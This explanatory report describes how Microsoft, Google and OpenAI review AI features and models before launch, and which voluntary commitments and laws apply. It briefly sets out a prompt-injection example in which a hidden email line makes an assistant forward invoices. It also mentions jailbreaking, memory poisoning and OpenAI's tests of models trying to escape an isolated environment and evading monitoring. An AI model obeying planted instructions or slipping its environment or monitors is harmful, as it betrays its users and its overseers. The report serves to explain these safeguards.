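# Common launch requirements for AI features at large technology companies

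## Launches, reviews and launch requirements

An AI feature is a product function that depends on an AI model, such as an assistant in an email program that drafts replies. At large technology companies, separate product teams build these features, and one model may serve many of them. A launch is the point at which a feature, or a significant change to it, becomes available to people outside the team that built it. A launch requirement is something the team must do or show before a launch, such as passing a test, publishing a document or obtaining an approval. Companies enforce these requirements at launch gates, which are points in the release process where a launch cannot proceed until the team has met its requirements or received a waiver. A waiver is a recorded decision by someone with authority to let the launch go ahead without meeting one of the requirements.

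Companies write these rules down largely because they launch too many products for any small group of experts to know well. Google counts as a launch any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application, and it has sometimes made up to 70 launches in a week, according to *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter by its reliability engineers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* reports that the company's specialists handled nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products between July 2025 and June 2026. In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the company was "standardizing launch requirements for AI-powered features".

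### From proposal to general release

Copilot Cowork is a useful example because Microsoft has published an account of its review. It works inside Microsoft 365, the company's office software, and carries out tasks that users describe in ordinary language, such as sending emails with attachments or scheduling meetings.

The product team starts by describing what it wants to build. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions, and software then assigns the requirements that fit the answers. This sorting of launches by risk is called triage. Cowork qualified for what Microsoft calls a Sensitive Use review because it acts on a user's behalf. The company's Office of Responsible AI runs these reviews for technologies whose foreseeable use or misuse could injure people, restrict their rights, or affect their legal status or opportunities in life. The office received more than 450 cases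 in the same twelve months.

The reviewers worked with the company's red team, which deliberately tries to make systems fail, to list the main risks. Users might "jailbreak" Cowork, or talk it out of its restrictions. Attackers might use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the system reads, such as an email or a web page. Cowork might also produce harmful content or get the work wrong. The product team then built its own tests for these risks. In its case study, Microsoft reports that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance", but it gives no scores or baseline. The team also added controls. Users must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless their original instruction gave permission. Cowork can reach only the data the user can reach, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees.

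Other specialists review launches alongside safety reviewers. Microsoft's *Manage a responsible generative AI solution*, a training unit for developers, lists legal, privacy, security and accessibility reviews as common before release. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a Google representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the company assigned lawyers to every product to check designs and plans for legal compliance. Employees can also serve as early users, and Microsoft calls its own IT organisation "Customer Zero".

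Microsoft then released Cowork outside the company in steps, through a staged rollout. A limited set of customers tried it for a few weeks, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork now generally available with usage-based billing*. Microsoft opened it to Frontier, its early-access programme, on 30 March 2026 and put it on general release on 16 June. Even then, Cowork was off by default, and each customer's administrators decided who could use it. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) lists audit logs among the controls in place on the first day, but data loss prevention, software that stops confidential material from leaving an organisation, as still "coming soon". Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, a type of public document the company began issuing in 2026, describes the feature's uses and limits.

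*Creating a Production Launch Plan* (Warner, Shipitsyn and Quinito, 2019) describes the formal launch stages that Google's engineers use. The Early Access Preview and Alpha contain only some of the features, often the riskiest, so that real customers try those first. Beta and General Availability follow. A team may also open a feature to 1% of users, then 2%, 5% and 10%, ready to stop and reverse at each step. Warner, Shipitsyn and Quinito warn of a point of no return, for example once the press has carried the announcement. Reviewers who object after that point have much less power.

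Someone has to give final approval for a launch. Warner and colleagues want one accountable owner for the whole launch plan and a written record of who made each decision and why. Google (2025) lists "leadership reviews" among its controls on AI. Microsoft names the teams that tested its Cowork feature but not the executive who approved it.

### Models, platform services and applications

A model is the trained system that turns an input into text, an image or an action. A platform service is a set of tools that developers use to build, adapt and run applications on top of models. An application is the product the user opens, and it may combine several models from several companies. At general release, Cowork ran on models from Anthropic, another AI developer, so Microsoft was responsible for a product whose central part it had not trained.

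Tests of the model alone miss much of what can go wrong. A model that refuses to help a tester with a theft can still leak documents when it is built into an email assistant. For example, an attacker might send the user a message with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the latest invoices. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the model treats the line as an instruction and follows it. In a chat window without access to email, the same mistake would only have produced an odd sentence.

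Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) describes a three-part defence: assuming that any untrusted text may contain unsafe instructions, detecting when the model departs from what the user asked, and keeping sensitive data and dangerous actions out of its reach. The product team decides how much the model can reach, so no test of the model can determine this. Attackers can also exploit memory, since a false "fact" planted in one session may influence later ones.

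Launch requirements also depend on who the users are. Microsoft counts emotional dependency and misplaced trust among the risks of conversational AI and considers them greater for children, so it puts age-based access controls and parental controls in the product. Its account of Copilot Health, a feature for medical questions, describes an adult who asks about mild calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. An answer can be factually correct about calf pain and still be unsafe for this person. The team therefore built the feature to ask follow-up questions and limited the first release to selected US adults.

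Much work can remain after the model tests, as it did with Microsoft's image generators. Testers first ran MAI-Image-1 without filters, and it produced some harmful images. They then switched the filters on, tested again with hostile prompts, added detectors and ran a public benchmark. A separate child-safety check later found a problem that the earlier rounds had missed. The model might draw children when nobody had asked for them, for instance in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team tightened the filter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. When the successor, MAI-Image-2, moved to Microsoft's developer platform, another round of tests led to stricter filtering of images of children, and the teams behind consumer applications added their own checks. Microsoft calls the remaining problems few and ambiguous, but its account includes no failure rates.

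### The older checklists

Much of this launch process is older than generative AI. In Google's early years, its engineering staff doubled every year, and new teams risked repeating old mistakes at launch. A few experienced engineers volunteered as advisers and wrote checklists. In 2004 the company set up a small full-time team of Launch Coordination Engineers, who audited new services, acted as gatekeepers by signing off on launches they judged safe, and were also told to make launches faster.

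Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, covers topics from server capacity and backups to security design review and staged rollouts. One item is a reminder not to crash the mail servers with automatic alerts. It seems to come from a real incident, which would fit the team's later guideline that every question needs a justification, ideally an earlier launch disaster. Every instruction must also be concrete enough for a developer to carry out. Adding a new question once required a vice-president's approval.

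The checklist was easy to read but hard to apply, and new launch engineers needed about six months of training. One engineer took 350 launches through it in three and a half years, and Google estimates that the whole team of about five handled more than 1,500 in that period. To keep up, the engineers used an almost trivial checklist for low-risk launches. A feature qualified, for example, if it needed no new server program and raised traffic by less than 10%. By 2008, about 30% of reviews were for low-risk launches.

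Microsoft built its security review in the same period. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) describe a process in which a product team has a security adviser (the "security buddy") from planning until release. Two to six months before the software is completed, a central team independent of the developers conducts a Final Security Review, which begins with a questionnaire and an interview. Reviewers recheck bugs that developers had dismissed as irrelevant to security, and major versions must also undergo simulated attacks. The review is meant mainly to tell senior management how well the product is likely to withstand attack, rather than to pass or fail it. Lipner and Howard report that outsiders found significantly fewer vulnerabilities in software that had gone through the process than in earlier versions. Both worked at Microsoft, though,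 and other improvements between versions may explain part of the drop.

The Intercept (2018) reported that by 2018 legal, privacy and security teams had to review every new Google product before launch.

These inherited review practices fit AI features awkwardly. A reliability engineer can determine whether a service has backups, but a model can give a harmless answer to a prompt today and a harmful answer to the same prompt tomorrow. Microsoft concedes that this makes "comprehensive and consistent safety testing difficult". Reviewers therefore often have to work with failure rates, and someone has to decide what rate is low enough.

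### The four NIST functions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a vocabulary for such decisions in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document that it is now revising. The framework's central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibility and trains its people.
- Map: it works out what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
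- Measure: it tests for those risks, before deployment and regularly afterwards.
- Manage: it decides which risks to treat first, acts on them and prepares for incidents.

NIST states that the actions in its AI Risk Management Framework "do not constitute a checklist", so a company cannot simply adopt them as its launch requirements. Each organisation chooses among the actions and sets its own risk tolerance. Two passages come close to a launch gate. After mapping, an organisation should know enough for an initial go/no-go decision, and under "manage" it determines whether development or deployment should proceed. Microsoft arranges its own rules under the framework's four functions and adds a central check before release.

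### The case for and against one standard

With one standard, similar features get similar treatment whichever team builds them. *Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017) reports that Google's common checklist helped make launch review results reproducible, and the company later turned it into a self-service tool that other teams reused. Teams can also share the work a requirement involves. Once Google had a common system for limiting traffic, its launch engineers could replace long sections of the checklist with a one-line instruction to use that system. A shared safety test similarly saves each team from having to invent its own.

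Lawyers have their own reason to want a written standard, because investors or regulators may use NIST publications, which often become industry practice, to judge a company's processes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). The briefing cites the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, which in 2016 matched the functions of NIST's cybersecurity framework to lapses it had alleged in enforcement cases. A company's records of its checks can help it, but they can also help someone suing the company if they show that checks were skipped.

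The most obvious drawback is delay. Google's engineers admit that by 2009 the difficulty of launching even a small new service there "had become a legend". They had already created the fast route for low-risk launches, which eased the problem but did not solve it. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that managers can come to see launch planning as an obstacle to delivering features. Pichai announced the common AI requirements in a note intended mainly to make Google faster.

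A common rule may also fit a particular product badly. Google could repair Gmail within hours or days by sending new code to browsers, but it could not do that with phones. Before Android launched, its engineers had to review the existing checklists with mobile specialists to see which items still made sense. The people behind Microsoft's security process were wary of "needless mandates and needless uniformity", as one of them put it in the company's *A Decade of SDL*. Microsoft's current AI rules address this by separating core requirements, which apply to everything, from scenario requirements, which apply only in named cases such as features that act on their own.

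A less obvious danger is that teams will complete a review questionnaire only to get approval, which wastes time and protects nobody. Google's launch engineers found that developers tend to sidestep a process they consider too burdensome, especially close to a deadline. In a conference talk on building privacy reviews, Douglas (2019) argued that a review team set up "just" to give approvals will not work, because its real task is to teach product teams to see the problems themselves.

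### Kinds of evidence

Much of what outsiders know about launch reviews comes from the companies that run them, and insiders sometimes contradict those companies. In 2018 four people who had worked on Dragonfly, Google's project for a censored search engine in China, told The Intercept that executives seemed intent on weakening its privacy review. In a statement preserved as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google spokesperson's statement re concerns over Project Dragonfly* (2018), Google replied that such reviews were "non-negotiable" and that the project had never reached the final one. Both accounts could be partly true, because executives can put pressure on a review long before its last stage. Neither a published rule nor a leak would settle the matter alone, and other kinds of evidence also have weaknesses.

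| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | What a company requires on paper | The company chooses what to publish, and teams may not comply |
| Legal texts | What a developer must do, and the penalties | A legal duty is no proof of compliance, and broad wording invites dispute |
| Leaked documents | How staff applied the rules in particular cases | The leaker selects the cases, and outsiders lack the context |
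| Interviews and surveys | How reviews work for the people inside them | Participants select themselves and may misremember |
| Experiments | Whether a checklist or test changes the result | Laboratory conditions differ from a real launch with a deadline |
| Failed launches | What got past the gates | Nobody outside can count the failures that the gates prevented |
| Outside audits | Whether practice matches promises | Auditors depend on what the company lets them see |

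## What companies' published rules require before an AI feature launches

Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook for AI, in 2019, revised it in 2022, and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it issued separate guidance on newer capabilities, such as long-term memory and agents that operate a computer. The company has now rebuilt these rules. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the new structure, which covers both the applications people use and the underlying models.

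### Microsoft's Standard after the rewrite

The Standard now has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for individual customers. The new Deployer Chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies and either gives to its own employees or offers to outsiders through its websites and products. Which chapter applies depends on who built the application, not who trained the model inside it, so Copilot Cowork falls under the Developer Chapter even though it uses Anthropic models.

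The Developer Chapter sets separate rules for models, platform services and applications. Microsoft groups these rules under three of the NIST functions (map, measure and manage), then divides them into core and scenario requirements. The first core requirement for every layer is to "know" the technology, which means identifying which capabilities or uses need further assessment. Scenario requirements cover cases such as frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and agentic AI (systems that carry out several steps on their own).

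Another scenario is what Microsoft calls sensitive interactions, which are open-ended conversations with a system that remembers its users and adapts to them across sessions. Teams building such systems must use techniques that prevent the system from behaving as if it were human, and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. Under the new structure, a team building a tool that tidies up spreadsheets should never see these requirements, because they aren't relevant to its work.

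Scenario requirements also connect the Standard to Microsoft's other policies. The company has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for advanced models that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety. The Standard's rules for frontier models impose the same obligations. AI systems with the most significant hacking capabilities face some of the strictest measures, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). Microsoft covers security separately in its Security Development Lifecycle, which now includes rules on agents' identities, access rights, memory and reliable shutdown.

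Under the Deployer Chapter, the team has less information, because Microsoft did not build the product and may know little about how its developer tested it. The team first reads the developer's documentation and checks whether the planned use is "sensitive" or "restricted". Restricted uses cannot go ahead, and sensitive ones go to review. The team then looks for risks in how people will use the application, including foreseeable misuse, and adds safeguards. It records any remaining risk and its reasons for proceeding. It also enters the application's intended uses and known limitations in an internal register, prepares an incident plan and makes sure trained staff can override or halt the system.

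### One standard for unlike features

Microsoft requires its teams to map each model's risks, but the risks they list can differ by product. Teams working on two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, concentrated on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. The list for MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that developers can build into many kinds of product, was longer and included cyber misuse and the risks of agents. A single fixed list would have either made the image teams check for hacking skills or let the reasoning team overlook them.

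Separate rules for each layer also make each team responsible only for what it can change. The teams behind the image models could filter violent and abusive pictures out of the training data. A team that builds an email assistant on someone else's model cannot filter that model's training data, but it can limit which mailboxes the assistant opens and require users to approve each message.

Microsoft can also add requirements for a new scenario without changing the rules for everyone else. In 2025 it set up an Emerging Technologies programme to examine new capabilities before any formal policy covers them. The programme's staff advise the first teams to build with a capability, and their advice can later become a core or scenario requirement.

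The structure moves much of the difficulty from writing the list to classifying the product, and a product's category can change. A homework helper that gains a memory and a friendly voice may become a companion for some children, and its team might not notice that the rules for sensitive interactions now apply. Core requirements have to be fairly general because they apply equally to products as different as an image model and an email assistant. One team could therefore meet a requirement to assess a risk with ten test prompts, while another uses ten thousand. Microsoft gives teams engineering guidance to narrow that gap, but it has not described the details that determine how well this works.

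The new Standard therefore resolves the objection for familiar kinds of features. It helps less when a feature doesn't fit any scenario yet, because the team has only the core rules and whatever early advice it can get.

### Who writes the rules and who answers for them

Microsoft reports that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new Standard, drawn from research, engineering, policy, security and product development. Policy, engineering and research staff now maintain the accompanying guidance together. Engineers can find it impossible to carry out rules written only by lawyers or ethicists, and Google's launch engineers had learned twenty years earlier that every instruction must be concrete enough to act on.

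Microsoft also analysed more than 100 existing and proposed laws so that product teams would not have to study each one. It plans to update the requirements regularly as laws and technology change and teams give feedback. This should keep the Standard current, but it also means a team may start work under one version and launch under another.

At Microsoft, the Responsible AI Council has top-level responsibility. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council and hold oversight meetings every quarter. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every area of the business, including engineering and sales. Each member relies on leaders within a division to put policy changes into practice. Below them, "responsible AI champions" in the product groups help colleagues apply the Standard in their daily work. A board committee also receives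 regular reports.

For an ordinary feature, the champions are probably the most important part of this arrangement and also the most exposed to pressure to launch. They know the product and are available while the design is still easy to change. But they work in groups whose managers want to ship, and a vice president who sits on the council may also have launch targets to meet. Microsoft has a few checks on this pressure. The Office of Responsible AI, which is outside the product groups, works on the sensitive cases, and the company has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. It also reports that 99% of employees have completed conduct training in which responsible AI is a prominent topic, though completing training is little evidence that a champion can delay a launch.

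### From questionnaire to review

Microsoft does not list the questions that its triage software uses to set a feature's risk level and requirements, but making them factual makes the answers easier to check. For example, a colleague can check whether a feature can send a message on the user's behalf. If asked whether the feature is dangerous, someone with a deadline may answer too optimistically, and a non-expert may not know.

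A wrong answer on the questionnaire can still send a feature to a review that is too light, and every later step would then follow the wrong rules. Microsoft has therefore added quality controls to check that each assessment suits the release. It has not published how many questionnaires its staff check or how often they change the result. Those figures would make it much easier to judge how reliable the triage is.

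The product team then completes the required assessments and records them in a central tool. Central teams run further tests on high-impact technologies, including the more capable general-purpose models and sensitive uses. Some of these tests are automated measurements on a shared platform. The company's AI Red Team does adversarial testing of new kinds of technology, and outside specialists help with severe risks such as biological weapons.

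A feature also goes to a Sensitive Use review, as Cowork did, if it could affect people's legal status or opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that prioritises access to healthcare would qualify because it affects people's opportunities. Microsoft's example of possible injury is a safety alert system for industrial workplaces, because people could be hurt if it failed. Computer vision in public spaces might restrict the right of assembly.

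These criteria depend on consequences, not on the kind of technology, so a very simple model may need a review when a sophisticated one doesn't. They also require judgement, because facts alone can't settle whether an injury would be "significant". This is one reason to have people look at these cases.

The nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in the year to June 2026 average about ten per working day. The Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 cases since 2019, and almost a quarter arrived in the year to June 2026. Nearly 30% of its recent cases were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of those custom systems were for healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were for financial services.

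If Microsoft's figures are right, agents made up about 30% of both the general reviews and the Sensitive Use reviews. That would be roughly 750 general cases but only about 140 Sensitive Use cases. The two counts may define agents differently or cover different products, but the gap suggests that most agents at Microsoft reach users without the closer review that Cowork received.

The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than the year before, or roughly one for every 25 general reviews. So most features must depend on tests by their own teams and on automated measurement. That may be reasonable for a feature that rewrites a paragraph, provided triage classified it correctly.

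### Refusals, delays and waivers

Microsoft's account of its release process does not include the number of launches that reviewers refused, delayed or allowed on a waiver. It is also unclear what the figure of nearly 2,500 refers to, because Microsoft describes it in different places as cases that employees submitted, reviews it conducted and releases it assessed. All three descriptions could be literally true only if every submission became a release. Microsoft probably worded them loosely, so readers cannot tell how many proposals never reached release.

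Microsoft publishes outcomes for some work other than launch reviews. In 2025 its security response centre escalated more than 600 reports to full AI safety or security cases. Of those cases, 28.0% turned out not to be vulnerabilities and 21.3% involved disclosure of information. Microsoft could probably publish a similar breakdown of launch reviews if the central tool records their results.

The count of refused launches may be missing for several reasons, some of them harmless. Reviewers may almost never refuse a launch because they join projects early, and teams fix or abandon weak proposals. Microsoft says it wants this expertise involved earlier in development. The reviews may also end in conditions instead of verdicts, much as the company's older Final Security Review was meant more to inform management than to pass or fail a product. Or the reviews may be weak and let nearly everything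 through with little change.

A refusal rate would not be enough to choose between these explanations, because a rate of 1% could come from a weak process or from an excellent one that catches problems at the design stage. It would be more useful to know how many launches changed because of a review, how long the delays lasted, and who signed the waivers. It would be most useful to know whether features with waivers later caused more incidents than the rest. Without any of this, people outside Microsoft can tell from the 2,500 reviews that the process is busy, but not how often it changed a launch.

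Some of the published rules require a project to stop. Restricted uses under the Deployer Chapter cannot go ahead, and the written reasons for accepting a remaining risk resemble a waiver record. In one of Microsoft's case studies, the marketing staff behind a customer assistant called Ask Microsoft run automated tests of its safety and of whether its answers match its sources, and they halt deployment if the results fall below the required level. The level and the number of halts are not public.

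### Google's two tracks

Google has separate launch processes for models and applications. A single forum, Launch Review at its research laboratory Google DeepMind, approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Applications go through the company's launch infrastructure, central reviews by risk experts, and various forums for particular kinds of application.

The two tracks probably differ because a company releases only a few important models a year, so one group of senior people can study each of them, while Google launches far too many product changes for a single committee to read the documents for all of them. With separate tracks, a danger that only appears in the product can go unaddressed, because the application team may assume that the model's reviewers have already dealt with it.

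Google's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its answers to a questionnaire for AI developers, describes separate tests of whether each application follows the policies that apply to it. The tests generally cover safety, privacy and security, and the results "help inform launch decisions". After launch, Google may repeat them to see whether the application still complies. It also checks whether a problem known from one application has turned up in others, which separate product teams could hardly do without common rules.

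Google also triages launches, but it describes the method only in outline. Staff use a map of known risks to see which ones matter for a given launch. Google has released a more concrete tool for outside developers, the SAIF Risk Self Assessment. They answer a questionnaire about their AI system and receive a checklist of security risks, such as prompt injection or tampering with training data, with suggested remedies. The tool works much like Microsoft's internal routing, but its results are not binding.

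Google first tests an AI product internally, then with trusted outside testers, and then opens it to a small portion of its users. It adds countries and languages in phases. Google requires additional testing and safeguards before it releases a product to people under 18.

Google's published descriptions leave some doubt about who decides whether to release a model. In 2025, Google wrote that DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a model's test results and that the council's decisions "inform releases". In 2026, it wrote that the Launch Review forum approves releases. The forum may have replaced the council or may work alongside it. A third body, the AGI Futures Council, includes senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It advises on long-term questions and does not review launches.

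Outsiders also learn more about models than about applications. When Google released its Gemini 3 model, it published a report on how it had tested for severe risks and why it judged the model safe to deploy. For applications, it tends to describe the safeguards of selected products. For example, the Gemini agent in Chrome must ask the user before it makes a payment, posts on social media or uses a password. This is close to Cowork's approval rule, but Google presents it as part of Chrome's design and does not say whether every agent it launches must meet the same condition.

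### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI applies its main checks to models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to a news report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

During research, OpenAI trains a model without live internet access and has teams of its models try to break out of the isolated environment. Before employees outside research can use a new model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitoring software can detect unsafe actions. Employees then work with it on the internet and inside company systems. Before releasing the model to the public, OpenAI must run more safety tests and review the alerts from employees' use. Outside parties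 also test the most capable models.

OpenAI, unlike many companies, treats use by its own staff as a launch with its own entry conditions rather than a convenient trial, because a capable agent with access to company systems can do damage before any customer sees it. Staff use can also reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when a limited group of staff used a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

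In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a requirement that would apply even earlier, during training. Developers would need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and at the time it was still developing a framework to turn the practice into rules.

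OpenAI's decision process is easier to follow than Google's. Staff prepare one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and another on its safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be deployed until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must already be in place during development.

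These rules address severe risks in powerful models and don't cover most of what a feature team would ask about, such as whether a summary tool is suitable for children. The distinction between models and products isn't always clear, though. OpenAI has also published findings under the framework for Operator, an agent that used a web browser, and for deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same title as Microsoft's policy but is a separate document. It takes its definitions from legislation and covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models that only its staff use.

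OpenAI has also said that it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, among other models, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes. Microsoft's account of its releases includes no such example. A named delay is better evidence that a company enforces its launch requirements than a description of those requirements, though it still comes from the company and does not show how many models launched on time.

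### Shared requirements

The three companies' rules have a good deal in common, even though OpenAI's apply mainly to models.

| | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, platform services, applications, and other companies' applications that it deploys | Models and applications, on separate tracks | Mainly frontier models |
| Sorting by risk | Factual questions lead to matching requirements | A risk map shows what matters for a launch | Thresholds of dangerous capability |
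| Testing before release | By the product team, with central tests for high-impact cases | Of the model and again of the application | Before staff use and again before public release |
| Reviewers | Central experts, and the Office of Responsible AI for Sensitive Uses | A DeepMind forum for models; central experts and product forums for applications | The Safety Advisory Group advises and leadership decides |
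| Gradual release | Previews and early-access groups | Staff, trusted testers, then a small share of users | Research, staff, then the public |
| Refusals, delays and waivers | No count in its account of releases | No figures in its account of launch reviews | No count, but one named delay |

The companies differ most in how much power their reviewers have. Google's forum approves model releases, which implies that it can withhold approval. OpenAI's advisory group can only recommend, and leaders with commercial goals may overrule it. One argument for this arrangement is that the board can hold those leaders responsible for the decision, but it also means that good advice from the group doesn't guarantee a good decision. Microsoft says its reviewers check that teams have dealt with the risks, but doesn't say what happens when a product group disagrees.

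### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Companies choose which examples to publish. Every product in Microsoft's case studies reached users in some form, so the studies show how a review can improve a product but not how it can stop one. Companies also publish counts of reviews, red-team exercises and trained employees, but these rise as a programme grows, whether or not the features become safer.

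Product documentation gives outsiders more specific information to check, but there is little of it. Microsoft had published 20 of its new application and platform cards by the time of its report. One card may cover many features, but most of the 2,500 features that went through review still have no public document that sets out their tests and limits.

Certificates from outside bodies help a little. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and its Foundry developer platform are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Google reports the same for Google Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app. The standard covers how a company sets up, maintains and improves its controls, so a certificate is good evidence that the paperwork and procedures exist, but not that a particular new feature passed its tests.

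On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover on-site work, discussions with employees and publication. If the assessors can publish criticism, their findings should carry more weight than the company's own reports about itself.

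The companies' admissions of problems deserve more trust than the rest of their accounts. OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that its tests had missed failures in a model its staff were already using, and Microsoft did not need to mention that its child-safety filter blocks harmless pictures. Published rules are also useful because employees, customers and regulators can quote them when a company breaks them.

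Published rules do not show whether a company has the staff to carry them out. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not settle the question, because it sets out who advises and who decides but not how many people do the testing.

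## What safety commitments and laws require at launch

Some launch requirements come from companies' promises to governments to test and report on their AI in certain ways. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require some of the same things. Product teams need to know whether each commitment or law applies to new models or to new features, because most launches at a large company add a feature to a model that is already public.

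### Voluntary commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made safety promises to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) begins with the broad principle that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public. The promises are narrower. The companies agreed to red-team each major release of a new model with help from outside experts, covering subjects such as weapons, hacking, bias and the model's use of tools. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant new model that describes its safety tests and limitations.

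A scope clause limits the promises about models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The promises therefore did not require a team that built a new product on GPT-4 the following week to test or report anything. What "current" means today is also unclear. If it refers to July 2023, almost every leading model since then is covered, but if the frontier moves as new models are released, only a model that beats all its rivals is covered. For a second group of companies that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead set the threshold at the most advanced model that each company had produced itself.

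The promise closest to a feature requirement concerns watermarks. The companies agreed to develop ways to mark the audio and images that their public systems generate, though again only for systems within scope. They exempted material that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as an assistant's default voice.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents) commits companies to assess the risks of a frontier model or system before deploying it and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they must not deploy the model or system. This is the clearest launch gate in any of the voluntary texts, but each company sets its own thresholds.

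The commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose AI that can match the most advanced models, although their repeated phrase "models or systems" could be read to include features. A general chat assistant might qualify, but a tool that summarises email probably would not, even if it uses a frontier model.

Companies can partly account for later products when they test a model. Google gives a frontier model extra tools and software when testing it for dangerous capabilities, so that the results better reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. Because this relies on a forecast of future features, it cannot replace testing the feature a team eventually builds.

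The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced a code of conduct through its Hiroshima process. The code covers "advanced AI systems", including generative ones, and addresses more harms than the Seoul text, such as privacy violations, discrimination and disinformation. Under the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, organisations should test their systems at several points, particularly before deployment, and publish a report on each significant new release. Where possible, they should also tell users when they are dealing with AI. An application could fall within this code more easily than within the Seoul commitments.

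The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* started in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) released a second version, which more than 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, pledged to use. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, so a company that builds features on someone else's model now has questions that fit its role. No launch has to wait for these reports, because they describe general practices and the OECD invites companies to update them once a year.

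The newest of these texts is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the company Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed.

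Developers of frontier models promise in Paris to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. None of these promises is tied to a release, and Stanciuc points out that the signatories agreed no shared limits on risk. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but the strength of that commitment will depend on whether the authorities set any. The Call also assigns responsibility to everyone in the AI industry according to their role, but lists specific duties only for policy makers and frontier developers.

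### Laws on frontier models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. A provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models adversarially, reporting incidents and keeping the models secure. The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

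A code of practice gives companies a recognised way to meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a company must decide before release whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company must also submit a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties.

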